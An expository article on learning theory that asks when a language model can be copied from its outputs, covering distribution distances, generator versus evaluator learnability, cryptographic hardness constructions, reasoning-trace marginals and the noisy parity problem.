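# The computational hardness of learning generative models from samples, and what it means for copying a language model

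## Language models as distributions, and what a copier may see

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a passage, it returns the probability that each token in a fixed list comes next. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. To write, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the passage and repeats. The companies with the strongest models mostly sell access to them and keep private the weights, the trained numbers that determine the probabilities. Anyone else who wants a model that behaves the same way has to reconstruct it from the original's outputs.

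Engineers often train a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" they own, which is called distillation. When the teacher's owner objects, it is usually called model stealing. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) ask what one can prove about when it succeeds. The question belongs to computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learner needs. Researchers in this field have found simple sources of random strings that no known algorithm can learn in reasonable time, however many strings it sees.

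### The model as a distribution

The theory ignores the network inside the model and keeps only the probabilities. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of $T$ tokens from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$. The fixed length is a convenience, since one can pad a shorter text with a blank token. With 50,000 tokens and a length of 100 there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences, so nobody can write the distribution down as a table. The model stores it implicitly, one next-token distribution at a time:

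$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

If the reply to a question starts with "Yes" with probability 0.6, and a full stop follows "Yes" with probability 0.9, then the reply starts with "Yes." with probability 0.54. Tewari (2025) points out in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that this factorisation is an exact law of probability and requires no assumptions about language. It also covers prompts, since a prompt is a prefix and the reply is a draw from the distribution of what follows it.

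Modern models compute a score for each token $y$, called its logit, and then make the probability $P(y)$ proportional to $e^{\text{logit}(y)}$. The operator may alter these probabilities before drawing a token. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens, and nucleus or top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$. The discarded tokens never appear under either setting, so a copier working from text can learn the adjusted distribution but not the probabilities the model had given those tokens, however much text it sees.

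### How far a copy is from the original

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{y}\left|P(y)-Q(y)\right|.$$

Suppose the original answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the copy answers "yes" with probability 0.75 and "no" with probability 0.25. The distance is $\tfrac12(0.25+0.25)=0.25$. If a judge sees one answer, which is equally likely to come from the original or the copy, the best possible judge names the source correctly with probability $\tfrac12(1+0.25)$, or 62.5%.

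KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected log-ratio of the true probability to the copied one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

In the same example, the KL divergence is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75)+0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25)$, about 0.21 bits. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) explains it as the number of extra bits per message needed to compress the original's output with a code built for the copy. It is also the copy's excess log loss, and language models are trained to minimise log loss.

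A small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance, because $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$ with KL in bits. But a small total variation distance does not imply a small KL divergence. If the original outputs "no" 1% of the time and "yes" otherwise, and the copy always outputs "yes", the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite because the copy gives probability zero to an output the original produces. So it matters which measure a theorem uses. Kearns and colleagues require small KL divergence, while Liu and Moitra require small total variation distance.

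Small errors at each token also add up over long texts, because the factorisation makes the KL divergence between two models of whole texts the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A copy with an average divergence of only 0.01 bits per token reaches 10 bits over a thousand tokens. The inequality above then guarantees nothing, since it bounds the distance by 1.86 and the distance can't exceed 1. Such a copy can do very well on the usual per-token scores and still be easy to tell from the original for a judge who reads a whole reply.

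### Enough data and enough time

Imagine that the copier has a list of $N$ candidate distributions and knows that one of them is the original, $P$. A simple method is to collect $m$ independent outputs, compute the probability that each candidate gives to the whole collection, and pick the highest. This is maximum likelihood. Take a bad candidate $Q$, one at distance at least $\varepsilon$ from $P$. The chance that $Q$ scores as high as $P$ is at most

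$$\Big(\sum_y\sqrt{P(y)Q(y)}\Big)^{m}\le(1-\varepsilon^2)^{m/2}\le e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

There are fewer than $N$ bad candidates, so the chance that any of them wins is below $N e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. To push this under a failure probability $\delta$, it suffices to take

$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of $N$. If each candidate corresponds to a secret subset of 100 positions, then $N=2^{100}$, and fewer than 15,000 samples are enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$. The same bound covers neural networks. A network with $W$ 16-bit weights is one of $2^{16W}$ candidates, so the sufficient number of samples grows in proportion to $W$.

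The 15,000 samples are enough to rule out every bad candidate, but the copier doesn't have time to search through them all. Scoring $2^{100}$ candidates at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

A class with a huge number of candidates can still be easy to learn. If the original produces 100 independent bits, each with its own bias rounded to a whole percentage, there are $101^{100}$ candidates, but a copier can estimate each bias by counting how often that bit is 1. The difficulty depends on whether the class has some structure that lets an algorithm avoid searching through every candidate. Learning theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the inverse of the allowed error. Doubling the size then multiplies the running time by a constant factor, whereas it would square the running time of an exhaustive search.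 Kearns and colleagues applied this standard to learning distributions, after a long statistical literature that had mostly asked how much data is needed. They also distinguished copies that produce text from copies that compute probabilities, which differ in difficulty.

### What the copier sees

A copier with sample access, the weakest position, sees independent outputs of the model and chooses nothing. This is roughly the position of someone who scrapes machine-written pages from the web or downloads transcripts that other users have published. In practice, such a collection mixes prompts, settings and often several models.

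With conditional sampling, the copier picks a prefix and receives a random continuation. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form of access for learning sequence models. The learner submits any history of length $t$ and receives the remaining $T-t$ symbols, drawn from the true conditional distribution and independent of all earlier draws. A commercial chat interface comes close to this, since the user supplies a conversation and the model generates the next message. But the definition also lets the copier supply the beginning of the reply, which some chat models don't allow. According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, some of its models continue a reply that the user has begun, while others return an error.

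People copy models this way on a large scale. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. The company returns its models' intermediate reasoning only in encrypted form, so even a paying user can read only part of the sequence the model generated.

Probability access means that the copier picks a prefix and receives the probabilities of the next token, or their logarithms. Golowich and colleagues assume that the copier receives a number for every token in the alphabet, and in December 2025 they wrote that many commercial interfaces support such queries. The leading interfaces now offer less. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* limits the answer to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and its strongest models return no log probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September,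 does not support them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop the request for log probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, which they can do with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirms that Gemini 3.X models no longer return log probabilities, which the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

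Finally, the copier may have the weights, for example by downloading an open-weight model. Copying the model then means copying a file, and no learning problem remains unless the copier wants a different or smaller network.

Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, anyone with the probabilities can draw continuations, and anyone who can draw continuations can start from the empty prefix and collect plain samples. Going the other way takes more work. A copier who sees only continuations needs about $1/p$ draws before a token of probability $p$ appears and its probability can be estimated. With a full table of log probabilities, the copier can read off the probability of even a one-in-a-billion token after one query.

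### Hidden Markov models

Much of the theory concerns a sequence model far simpler than a modern network. A hidden Markov model emits symbols from an unseen state, which changes at random at each step. Liu and Moitra call such models in some sense the original language model and trace them back to Claude Shannon's work of 1951. To specify one, give the probabilities $\mu$ of the starting state, the probabilities $A(s'\mid s)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the probabilities $B(x\mid s)$ of emitting symbol $x$ in state $s$. The probability of a string is then a sum over all the paths that the hidden state could have taken:

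$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_T}\mu(s_1)B(x_1\mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}A(s_t\mid s_{t-1})B(x_t\mid s_t).$$

A simple example has two states, $a$ and $b$, equally likely at the start. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. State $a$ emits 0 with probability 0.9, and state $b$ emits 0 with probability 0.2; otherwise they emit 1. The first symbol is 0 with probability $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2=0.55$. Adding up the probabilities of the four possible state paths gives the string 00 a probability of 0.376. So after a 0, the next symbol is 0 with probability $0.376/0.55$, about 0.68. This is higher than 0.55 because the first 0 makes state $a$ more likely, and the state tends to persist.

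Someone who knows the parameters can compute the sum without listing its $2^T$ terms, by keeping one running total for each state and updating the totals at every symbol. Generating strings and computing their probabilities are therefore both easy. Kakade and colleagues note that maximum likelihood needs little data to recover the model from its strings, as in the finite case above, but that nobody knows an efficient way to carry it out for hidden Markov models in general.

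### What a hardness proof establishes

Failure to find an algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. Proofs of hardness work by reduction, since no one can check every possible algorithm. The prover starts from a problem that people have good reason to think is hard, and shows how to quickly turn any instance of it into samples from a distribution in the class under study. The prover then shows that a good copy of that distribution would reveal the answer to the instance. An efficient learner for the class would therefore solve the problem efficiently, so if the problem is hard, no such learner exists.

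Kearns and colleagues gave two such proofs. One covers distributions generated by small probabilistic automata and assumes that the noisy parity problem is hard. In that problem, a learner must find a secret subset of bit positions from example bit strings, each labelled by whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, with some labels wrong. The other proof covers distributions generated by arbitrary small circuits and assumes only that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but any efficient algorithm can invert it on at most a negligible fraction of random inputs. The standard candidate is multiplication of large primes. A laptop multiplies two 300-digit primes instantly, but no one has published an efficient method for recovering them from the product on a conventional computer.

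These hardness results rest on unproved assumptions because an unconditional proof, for any class whose members have easily computed probabilities, would also prove that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, a learner could efficiently find the best-fitting candidate in any such class. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not supply a one-way function, since P ≠ NP concerns the hardest instances of a problem and a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random ones. The existence of one-way functions is about as safe as an unproved assumption gets, because most of modern cryptography would collapse without them, while the hardness of noisy parity is a more specific assumption.

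These assumptions imply worst-case hardness, which means that every efficient learner fails on some member of the class. Which member that is depends on the learner. No single distribution is hard for every learner, because a program that ignores its data and always outputs the same hidden Markov model learns that one model perfectly. The result also doesn't show that a typical member is hard to learn. In cryptographic proofs, the learner fails with high probability on a randomly chosen secret, but the distributions that encode such secrets may be a tiny fraction of the class.

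Hidden Markov models are hard to learn in the worst case because some of them encode noisy parity. But Liu and Moitra list polynomial-time algorithms for large families of these models, including those whose transition and emission tables have full rank (no row is a weighted sum of the others) and those whose tables have undergone a small random perturbation. The two-state example above has full rank, so a copier could learn it efficiently from samples.

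A hardness theorem about a class that contains a deployed language model does not by itself guarantee that the model is hard to copy, because the model was trained on text rather than chosen to be hard to learn. Positive theorems carry over more readily. An algorithm that provably learns every member of a class also learns the deployed model, provided that the model belongs to the class and the interface gives the access the proof assumes.

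## Copies that produce text and copies that compute probabilities

In 1994 Kearns and colleagues formally defined the two kinds of copy, those that produce text and those that compute probabilities. They showed that a class of distributions can be easy to copy in one sense but apparently impossible in the other.

In their model, the original is a distribution $D$ over strings of $n$ bits, and the learner knows a class of distributions that contains $D$. The learner receives an error bound $\varepsilon$, an allowed failure probability $\delta$ and independent draws from $D$. It must output a circuit, which is a fixed network of logic gates, in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The circuit is either a generator, which turns uniformly random bits into a string, or an evaluator, which takes a string and returns a probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distribution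 that the circuit defines must lie within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of $D$.

"Generator" and "evaluator" describe what the learner outputs. The learner sees samples in both cases, so it can learn an evaluator without seeing any probabilities. The terms vary in later work. Tewari uses "generation" and "density estimation", and *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling* (2022) keeps the 1994 definitions but calls learning an evaluator "density modelling".

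With unlimited computing time, a generator can be converted into an evaluator, and an evaluator into a generator. As Tewari explains, anyone with a generator that uses $r$ random bits can compute a string's probability by running it on all $2^r$ inputs and counting the share that produce the string. Anyone with an evaluator can list every string with its probability and sample from the list. Both methods take exponential time. Estimating the probability from a sample of the generator's outputs doesn't work for long strings either. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips has a probability below $10^{-30}$, so it will almost certainly never appear in the sample.

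### Circuits of OR gates

The clearest example is a simple kind of circuit that flips fair coins $a, b, c, \dots$, which the learner never sees. Each of the $n$ output bits is the OR of at most $k$ coins, so it is 0 only if all of its coins are 0. Outputs can share coins, which makes them correlated.

Drawing a string from such a circuit takes almost no computation, but Kearns and colleagues proved that computing the probability of a given string can be #P-hard once the gates have three inputs. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a set of constraints, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. The proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to assign 0 or 1 to a set of variables so that every pair on a given list contains at least one 1. Finding one such assignment is easy, since setting every variable to 1 works, but counting them all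 is #P-hard.

To encode this problem, the circuit has one coin $x_i$ for each variable and one "switch" coin $z_{ij}$ for each possible pair. For each pair, it outputs both $z_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}$ OR $x_i$ OR $x_j$. The count can be recovered from the probability of the string in which every three-input gate outputs 1 and the switches are 0 for the listed pairs and 1 for the rest. A gate whose switch is 1 always outputs 1, so only the listed pairs impose a constraint, which is that at least one of $x_i$ and $x_j$ must be 1. With three variables and the list $(x_1,x_2),(x_2,x_3)$, the three switches take the required values with probability 1/8, and 5 of the 8 assignments satisfy both pairs. The string therefore has probability 5/64, and anyone who can compute that probability can multiply it by 64 to get the number of satisfying assignments.

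A learner can nevertheless recover the whole circuit from samples. Suppose that $y_1 = a \text{ OR } b$ and $y_2 = b \text{ OR } c$. A gate with $m$ inputs outputs 0 with probability $2^{-m}$. Each of these outputs is 0 in a quarter of the samples, so each gate has two inputs. Both are 0 in an eighth of the samples, so the two gates depend on three coins in total and share $2+2-3=1$ of them. With no shared coin the fraction would be 1/16, and with two it would be 1/4. Since no other values are possible, a rough estimate is enough to get an exact answer. In 1,000 samples, both outputs should be 0 about 125 times, which is easy to distinguish from the 63 or 250 expected with no shared coin or two.

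The learner then adds gates one at a time. Say that a third gate also has two inputs, and that its output is 0 together with $y_1$ an eighth of the time and together with $y_2$ a sixteenth of the time. It shares one coin with the first gate and none with the second, so its inputs are $a$ and a new coin $d$. (The names are arbitrary, but the wiring is not.)

The output frequencies of pairs of gates don't always determine how the gates are wired. If every pair among three two-input gates shares one coin, the gates could be $a$ OR $b$, $a$ OR $c$ and $a$ OR $d$, or $a$ OR $b$, $b$ OR $c$ and $a$ OR $c$. Both circuits have the same pairwise frequencies, but all three outputs are 0 with probability 1/16 in the first and 1/8 in the second. Kearns and colleagues used a combinatorial theorem by Kahn, Linial and Samorodnitsky to show that the learner never has to examine more than $2\log_2 k+2$ gates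 at once. The running time is polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $k$, though it grows faster than exponentially in $k$.

The learner ends up with a perfect generator for a distribution whose probabilities may be infeasible to compute. Every such generator circuit has an exact evaluator of polynomial size only if polynomial-size circuits can solve every #P problem. The argument is weaker for approximate copies, because an evaluator with a small KL divergence may still be badly wrong about individual strings, including those used in the proof. Kearns and colleagues therefore conclude only that efficient learning with an evaluator is unlikely.

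If parity gates replace the OR gates, so that an output is 1 when an odd number of its coins are 1, an efficient learner can find both an exact generator and an exact evaluator. Each output bit is then either a fixed parity of earlier output bits or a fresh fair coin, and the learner finds out which by solving linear equations. If $\ell$ of the bits are fresh, every string that fits the equations has probability $2^{-\ell}$ and every other string has probability 0. This method fails when there is noise, and the 1994 hardness proof for probabilistic automata depends on that failure. That proof rules out only evaluators. For generators, Kearns and colleagues could prove hardness only for arbitrary small circuits.

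### Copying by keeping the sample

A class can also be hard to evaluate because the learner can't find the evaluators, even if every distribution in the class has a small one. Kearns and colleagues built such a class, Hidden Coin, using arithmetic modulo $N$, the product of two secret primes. A number is a square modulo $N$ if it is the remainder of some $x^2$ after division by $N$. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly check whether a number is a square. Under the quadratic residue assumption, which is standard in cryptography, no efficient algorithm without the primes can tell squares from suitably chosen non-squares much better than by guessing.

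Each distribution in the class has a fixed non-square $z$ and a bias $r$. The original picks a random $x$, then outputs $x^2$ modulo $N$ (heads) with probability $r$ and $zx^2$ modulo $N$ (tails) otherwise. Each output also includes $N$. With $N=21$ and $z=5$, heads gives 1, 4 or 16 and tails gives 5, 17 or 20. Unless $r$ is exactly ½, heads and tails have different probabilities, so a good evaluator would distinguish squares from non-squares and break the assumption.

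The learner can easily generate new outputs by storing all its samples, picking one at random, and multiplying it by a fresh random square. The multiplication keeps heads as heads and tails as tails. In the small example, with 4 as the square, a stored 17 (tails) becomes 68, which leaves remainder 5 (also tails), and a stored 16 (heads) becomes 64, which leaves remainder 1 (also heads). The copy therefore reproduces the bias up to sampling error, although the learner can't tell which of its stored numbers are heads and never finds out what the bias is.

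However, the copy is large. To get the bias right within $\varepsilon$, the learner has to store on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ numbers, or about 10,000 for an error of 0.01 and a million for 0.001. This size bears on an old principle about learning and compression, which learning theorists call Occam's razor. An efficient algorithm that can always find a short explanation of a random sample is a learning algorithm. The converse also holds in the standard theory of learning yes-or-no functions from labelled examples. Any efficiently learnable class of small circuits has an efficient learner whose output size grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so that learner has to discard most of its sample.

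Hidden Coin seems to be a counterexample to the converse. The primes, $z$ and $r$ give a short description of the distribution, and a learner with unlimited time could factor $N$ and count the heads. But Kearns and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the size of any efficiently learned generator must grow as some power of $1/\varepsilon$. *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) proved a bound of this kind for a different class. According to Tewari, every efficient generator for that class with error $\varepsilon$ has size at least of order $1/\varepsilon$. Naor's construction uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into a long string that looks random, and nobody knows whether natural families of distributions behave the same way. Still, a successful copy need not contain a compact description of the original, even when one exists.

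### Signatures that anyone can check and nobody can forge

Naor's title refers to another result, a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently produce an evaluator but not a generator.

We can often check an answer that we can't produce. Suppose a distribution outputs one of the two prime factors of a public 600-digit number, each with probability ½. An evaluator only has to do a division, but a generator has to factor the number. This distribution still isn't hard to learn, because a single sample reveals both factors. Naor needed distributions whose existing samples don't help in generating new ones.

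Digital signatures have this property. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Suppose the original outputs its public key, a random $n$-bit message and the message's signature. For simplicity, suppose also that each message has exactly one valid signature. The learner can read the public key from its first sample and use it to compute the exact probability of any output, which is $2^{-n}$ if the output contains that key and a correctly signed message, and 0 otherwise.

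Now suppose the learner also had a generator within total variation distance ½ of the original. A fresh draw from the original is never invalid and almost never repeats a message from the learner's sample, so the generator can produce invalid or repeated outputs at most about half the time. The rest of its outputs are forgeries, meaning new messages with valid signatures. The learner therefore cannot feasibly find such a generator if forging signatures is infeasible.

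Naor's actual construction is more complicated. *Learning from satisfying assignments*, by De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, describes it as a modification of signature schemes based on non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs, which are single messages that prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. The hardness result is only as certain as the cryptographic assumptions behind those schemes.

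De and colleagues found the same obstacle in a less artificial setting, where the learner sees random solutions to an unknown logical formula and has to produce more of them. An earlier version of their work, *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (2012), splits the task into reconstructing the formula and then sampling from its solutions. When the formula is a list of clauses with three variables each, reconstruction is easy because the learner can keep every possible clause that no sample violates. This describes almost exactly which strings are allowed, but under a cryptographic assumption, no learner can produce a new one, even in subexponential time.

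### Where language models stand

A next-token model is both a generator and an evaluator, because one can use its next-token probabilities either to draw a text or to compute the probability of a given text. Tewari notes that several other kinds of generative model don't offer both uses. Generative adversarial networks, which turn random noise directly into an image or other output, don't give probabilities. Variational autoencoders give only a bound on the probability, and for diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up step by step, the exact probability is typically intractable to compute.

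Next-token models can both produce text and compute its probability because they compute the probability of each token given the text so far. An evaluator of complete strings doesn't have to do this. In the signature example, the learner can compute the probability of every complete output. If it could also compute the probability of the next bit of a signature given the earlier bits, it could write a valid signature one bit at a time.

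So a copier who insists on a next-token model has to learn both a generator and an evaluator. No efficient learner can find such a model for Naor's class, because it would be a generator, or for Hidden Coin, because it would be an evaluator. A generator of another form is easy to learn for Hidden Coin.

The distinction matters again for models that write a reasoning trace $z$ before their answer $y$ to a question $x$. Such a model is still an evaluator of the trace and answer together. But the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every trace that could precede it:

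$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z).$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) both distinguish this sum over traces from the probability that the model gives to the answer when it writes no trace. Suppose half of the traces the model writes for a question lead to the answer "12" with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.2. The model answers "12" with probability 0.55. The token probabilities from a single run would show 0.9 or 0.2, and asking for the answer without a trace could give a different number.

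It is easy to sample from the sum by having the model write a trace and an answer, then deleting the trace. Unless some shortcut exists, computing the sum exactly means adding about $10^{4{,}700}$ terms for traces of 1,000 tokens from an alphabet of 50,000. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treats this average over traces as the main technical difficulty in training on answers alone.

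One can estimate the sum by drawing traces and averaging $P(y\mid x,z)$ over them. With 2,500 traces the typical error is at most 0.01, which is accurate enough to find the most common short answer. Practitioners mostly want that answer, and in the popular self-consistency method they draw several traces and take a majority vote on the answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes a softer version, which writes one answer with support from several sampled traces and improved results on mathematics and coding benchmarks. But an error of 0.01 is too large for estimating the probability of a page-long answer, or of a short one that appears once in a million runs.

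Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm computes the exact sum in the worst case. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proves that language models with reasoning traces can represent the same distributions over strings as probabilistic Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a randomised program. Such a model can represent the OR-gate circuits by listing the coin flips in its trace and the ORs in its answer. Each token is then simple to compute from the ones before it, but the probability of the answer alone can be #P-hard to compute. A small next-token copy that gave the answers directly, with no trace, could not match all such models exactly, because it would be an evaluator for the OR-gate distributions, but a copy that also flips coins in a trace can match them.

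The sum may be easy to approximate well even when it is hard to compute exactly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proved that models with randomly drawn reasoning traces can estimate, in polynomial time and to any chosen relative accuracy, some counts that are intractable to compute exactly. The worst-case theorems don't settle whether a deployed model's answer probabilities are hard to approximate, which depends on the model and the question.

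A copier who has questions and answers but no traces may want to fill in the missing traces. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) studies this problem of drawing a trace from the model's distribution given both the question and the answer. If the model's probabilities are available, the copier can easily score any proposed trace up to a constant factor. The hard part is instead drawing one, which can be infeasible. Suppose the question is a 600-digit product of two primes, the trace is a random guess at a factor, and the answer is "yes" if the guess is right. Drawing a trace that leads to "yes" then amounts to factoring the number.

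## Noisy parity and hidden Markov models

The 1994 hardness proof for probabilistic automata and the later proofs for hidden Markov models rest on the noisy parity problem. In this problem, a learner must find a secret subset $S$ of $n$ positions. Each example is a string $x$ of $n$ fair coin flips followed by a label $y$. The label is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the secret positions and 0 otherwise, except that the source flips the label with a fixed probability $\eta$. For example, if $S=\{1,3,4\}$, the string 10110 has three 1s in the secret positions, so its label is 1, or 0 if the source flips it. The learner may draw as many examples as it has time to read. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise, or LPN.

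Without noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and the learner can solve for $S$ as it did for the circuits of parity gates. But this method adds equations together, and when the labels are noisy, it adds their errors too. By the end, each equation combines dozens of examples, and its label is correct barely more than half the time.

### An instance with 100 bits

Take $n=100$ and $\eta=0.1$. A label that is wrong 10% of the time carries $1-H(0.1)$ bits of information, where

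$$H(\eta)=-\eta\log_2\eta-(1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta).$$

This comes to 0.531 bits, so identifying a 100-bit secret takes at least $100/0.531$, or roughly 190, examples. With 300 examples, the true subset disagrees with about 30 of the labels and a wrong one with about 150. The chance that any of the $2^{100}$ wrong subsets disagrees with 50 or fewer is below 1%. A few hundred examples are therefore enough to identify the secret, but an exhaustive search for it has to go through $2^{100}$ subsets.

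A learner can do much better than exhaustive search. It can pick 100 examples from a large pool, assume that all of their labels are right, solve the equations and check the solution against other examples. All 100 labels are right with probability $0.9^{100}$, about 1 in 38,000. Only 29% of random systems of this size have a unique solution, so the learner needs about 130,000 attempts, which take a laptop a few seconds. At 1,000 bits, the probability that all the labels are right falls to about $2\times10^{-46}$, which makes the method impractical. The hardness assumption is about how the work grows with $n$, so an easy 100-bit instance doesn't contradict it.

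Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a faster method that still adds examples together but keeps the sums short. The sum of two examples is another example of the same secret, and its label is wrong if exactly one of the original labels was wrong, which has probability $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$. Define the signal as 1 minus twice the error rate. It is 0.8 for an original example and 0.64 for a sum of two. For a sum of $t$ independent examples it is

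$$(1-2\eta)^t.$$

For the 100-bit instance, the learner could cut the positions into five blocks of 20 and start with 5 million examples. It sorts them into $2^{20}$ bins (about a million) according to their first block. In each bin, it picks one example, adds it to each of the others and then discards it. The remaining strings have only zeros in the first block. The learner does the same for the second, third and fourth blocks. Each round discards at most $2^{20}$ examples, so about 800,000 are left after the fourth. Each of these is the sum of 16 originals and has a signal of $0.8^{16}\approx0.028$.

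These strings are zero everywhere except in the last 20 positions, so the learner can test every subset of those 20. The right subset agrees with about 411,000 of the 800,000 labels and a wrong one with about 400,000, give or take 450 or so, so the learner can easily tell them apart. It finds the other secret positions by repeating the procedure with a different block left to the end.

Using more blocks makes each block shorter, so the learner needs fewer examples to find matches, but each extra block doubles the number of examples in each sum. The best compromise is about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ blocks, with about $\sqrt n$ examples in each sum. The time and the number of examples are then both $2^{\Theta(n/\log n)}$, which is only slightly less than exponential in $n$ (*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, 2026). At 1,000 bits and 10% noise, splitting the bits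 into eight blocks of 125 requires around $2^{125}$ examples.

### How safe the assumption is

In Kearns and colleagues' formulation, the Noisy Parity Assumption is that for some constant noise rate below ½, no efficient algorithm learns parities from uniformly random examples. Blum and colleagues' algorithm is still the fastest known for an unrestricted secret parity at a constant noise rate.

Faster attacks exist for special secrets. If $S$ has only $k$ positions, exhaustive search tries about $(n/k)^k$ cases. Dachman-Soled, Gong and colleagues improved the exponent at constant noise rates by using block merging as a subroutine, and *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2025) gives an algorithm that takes about $(\eta n/k)^k$ steps, far fewer when the noise is low. Blum and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for secrets whose positions all lie among the first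 $O(\log n\log\log n)$, where exhaustive search takes slightly more than polynomial time. None of these attacks is efficient against a secret that includes each position with probability ½.

Such random secrets are also as hard to learn as any others. Given examples of an unknown $S$, a learner can choose a random subset $R$ and add the parity of $x$ on $R$ to every label. The new examples have a uniformly random secret, and if the learner finds it, it can recover $S$ because it knows $R$. An algorithm that worked for even 1% of secrets would therefore work for all of them after a few hundred tries with different choices of $R$.

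In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the standard satisfiability problem for logical formulas takes exponential time. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ on formulas with $n$ variables. Even if someone could write an $n$-bit instance of noisy parity as a formula with only $n$ variables, this would be slower than the older method for noisy parity, which takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. None of the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has a title about noisy parity.

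Learning with errors is a more closely related problem. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes it as the same system of noisy equations, but with arithmetic modulo a larger number $q$ and small errors centred on 0. At the end of November, Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) reported that an AI had discovered a quantum algorithm for two versions of learning with errors that have extra algebraic structure. Much of the new "post-quantum" cryptography depends on these versions. The algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, which is only a little above polynomial, but its constants make it impractical. The examples in noisy parity have no such structure, and the algorithm doesn't solve that problem. Still, the discovery shows that years of failed attempts to solve a problem in this family are weaker evidence of its hardness than they seemed.

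Cryptographers would prefer to derive the hardness of noisy parity from a worst-case assumption. The natural candidate is the hardness of the nearest codeword problem, in which the strings $x$ can be arbitrary instead of random. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) describes two results of this kind. One applies only to noise rates that approach ½ as $n$ grows. The other reaches constant noise rates, but it assumes that no algorithm running in time $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ can solve the nearest codeword problem with noise of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is much stronger than assuming that no polynomial-time algorithm can.

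### An automaton that emits noisy parity

Noisy parity becomes a problem of copying a distribution if we treat each example as one string, with the label as its last bit. Kearns and colleagues built a small machine that produces exactly these strings. It has two tracks, numbered 0 and 1, each with one state per position. The machine starts on track 0, and at every step it emits a fair random bit and moves one state forward. It changes tracks if the position is in $S$ and the bit is 1, and otherwise stays on its track. The track number therefore always equals the parity of the bits emitted so far at positions in $S$. At the end, the machine emits its track number with probability $1-\eta$ and the other bit with probability $\eta$.

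For three input bits and $S=\{1,3\}$, suppose the machine emits 1, 0, 1. The first bit moves it to track 1, the second makes no difference and the third moves it back to track 0, so the label is 0 with probability 0.9. A machine for 100 input bits has about 200 states. Anyone who knows $S$ can run it and compute the probability of any string, which is $2^{-100}$ times 0.9 or 0.1. A compact generator and a compact evaluator therefore both exist, and the only difficulty is finding them.

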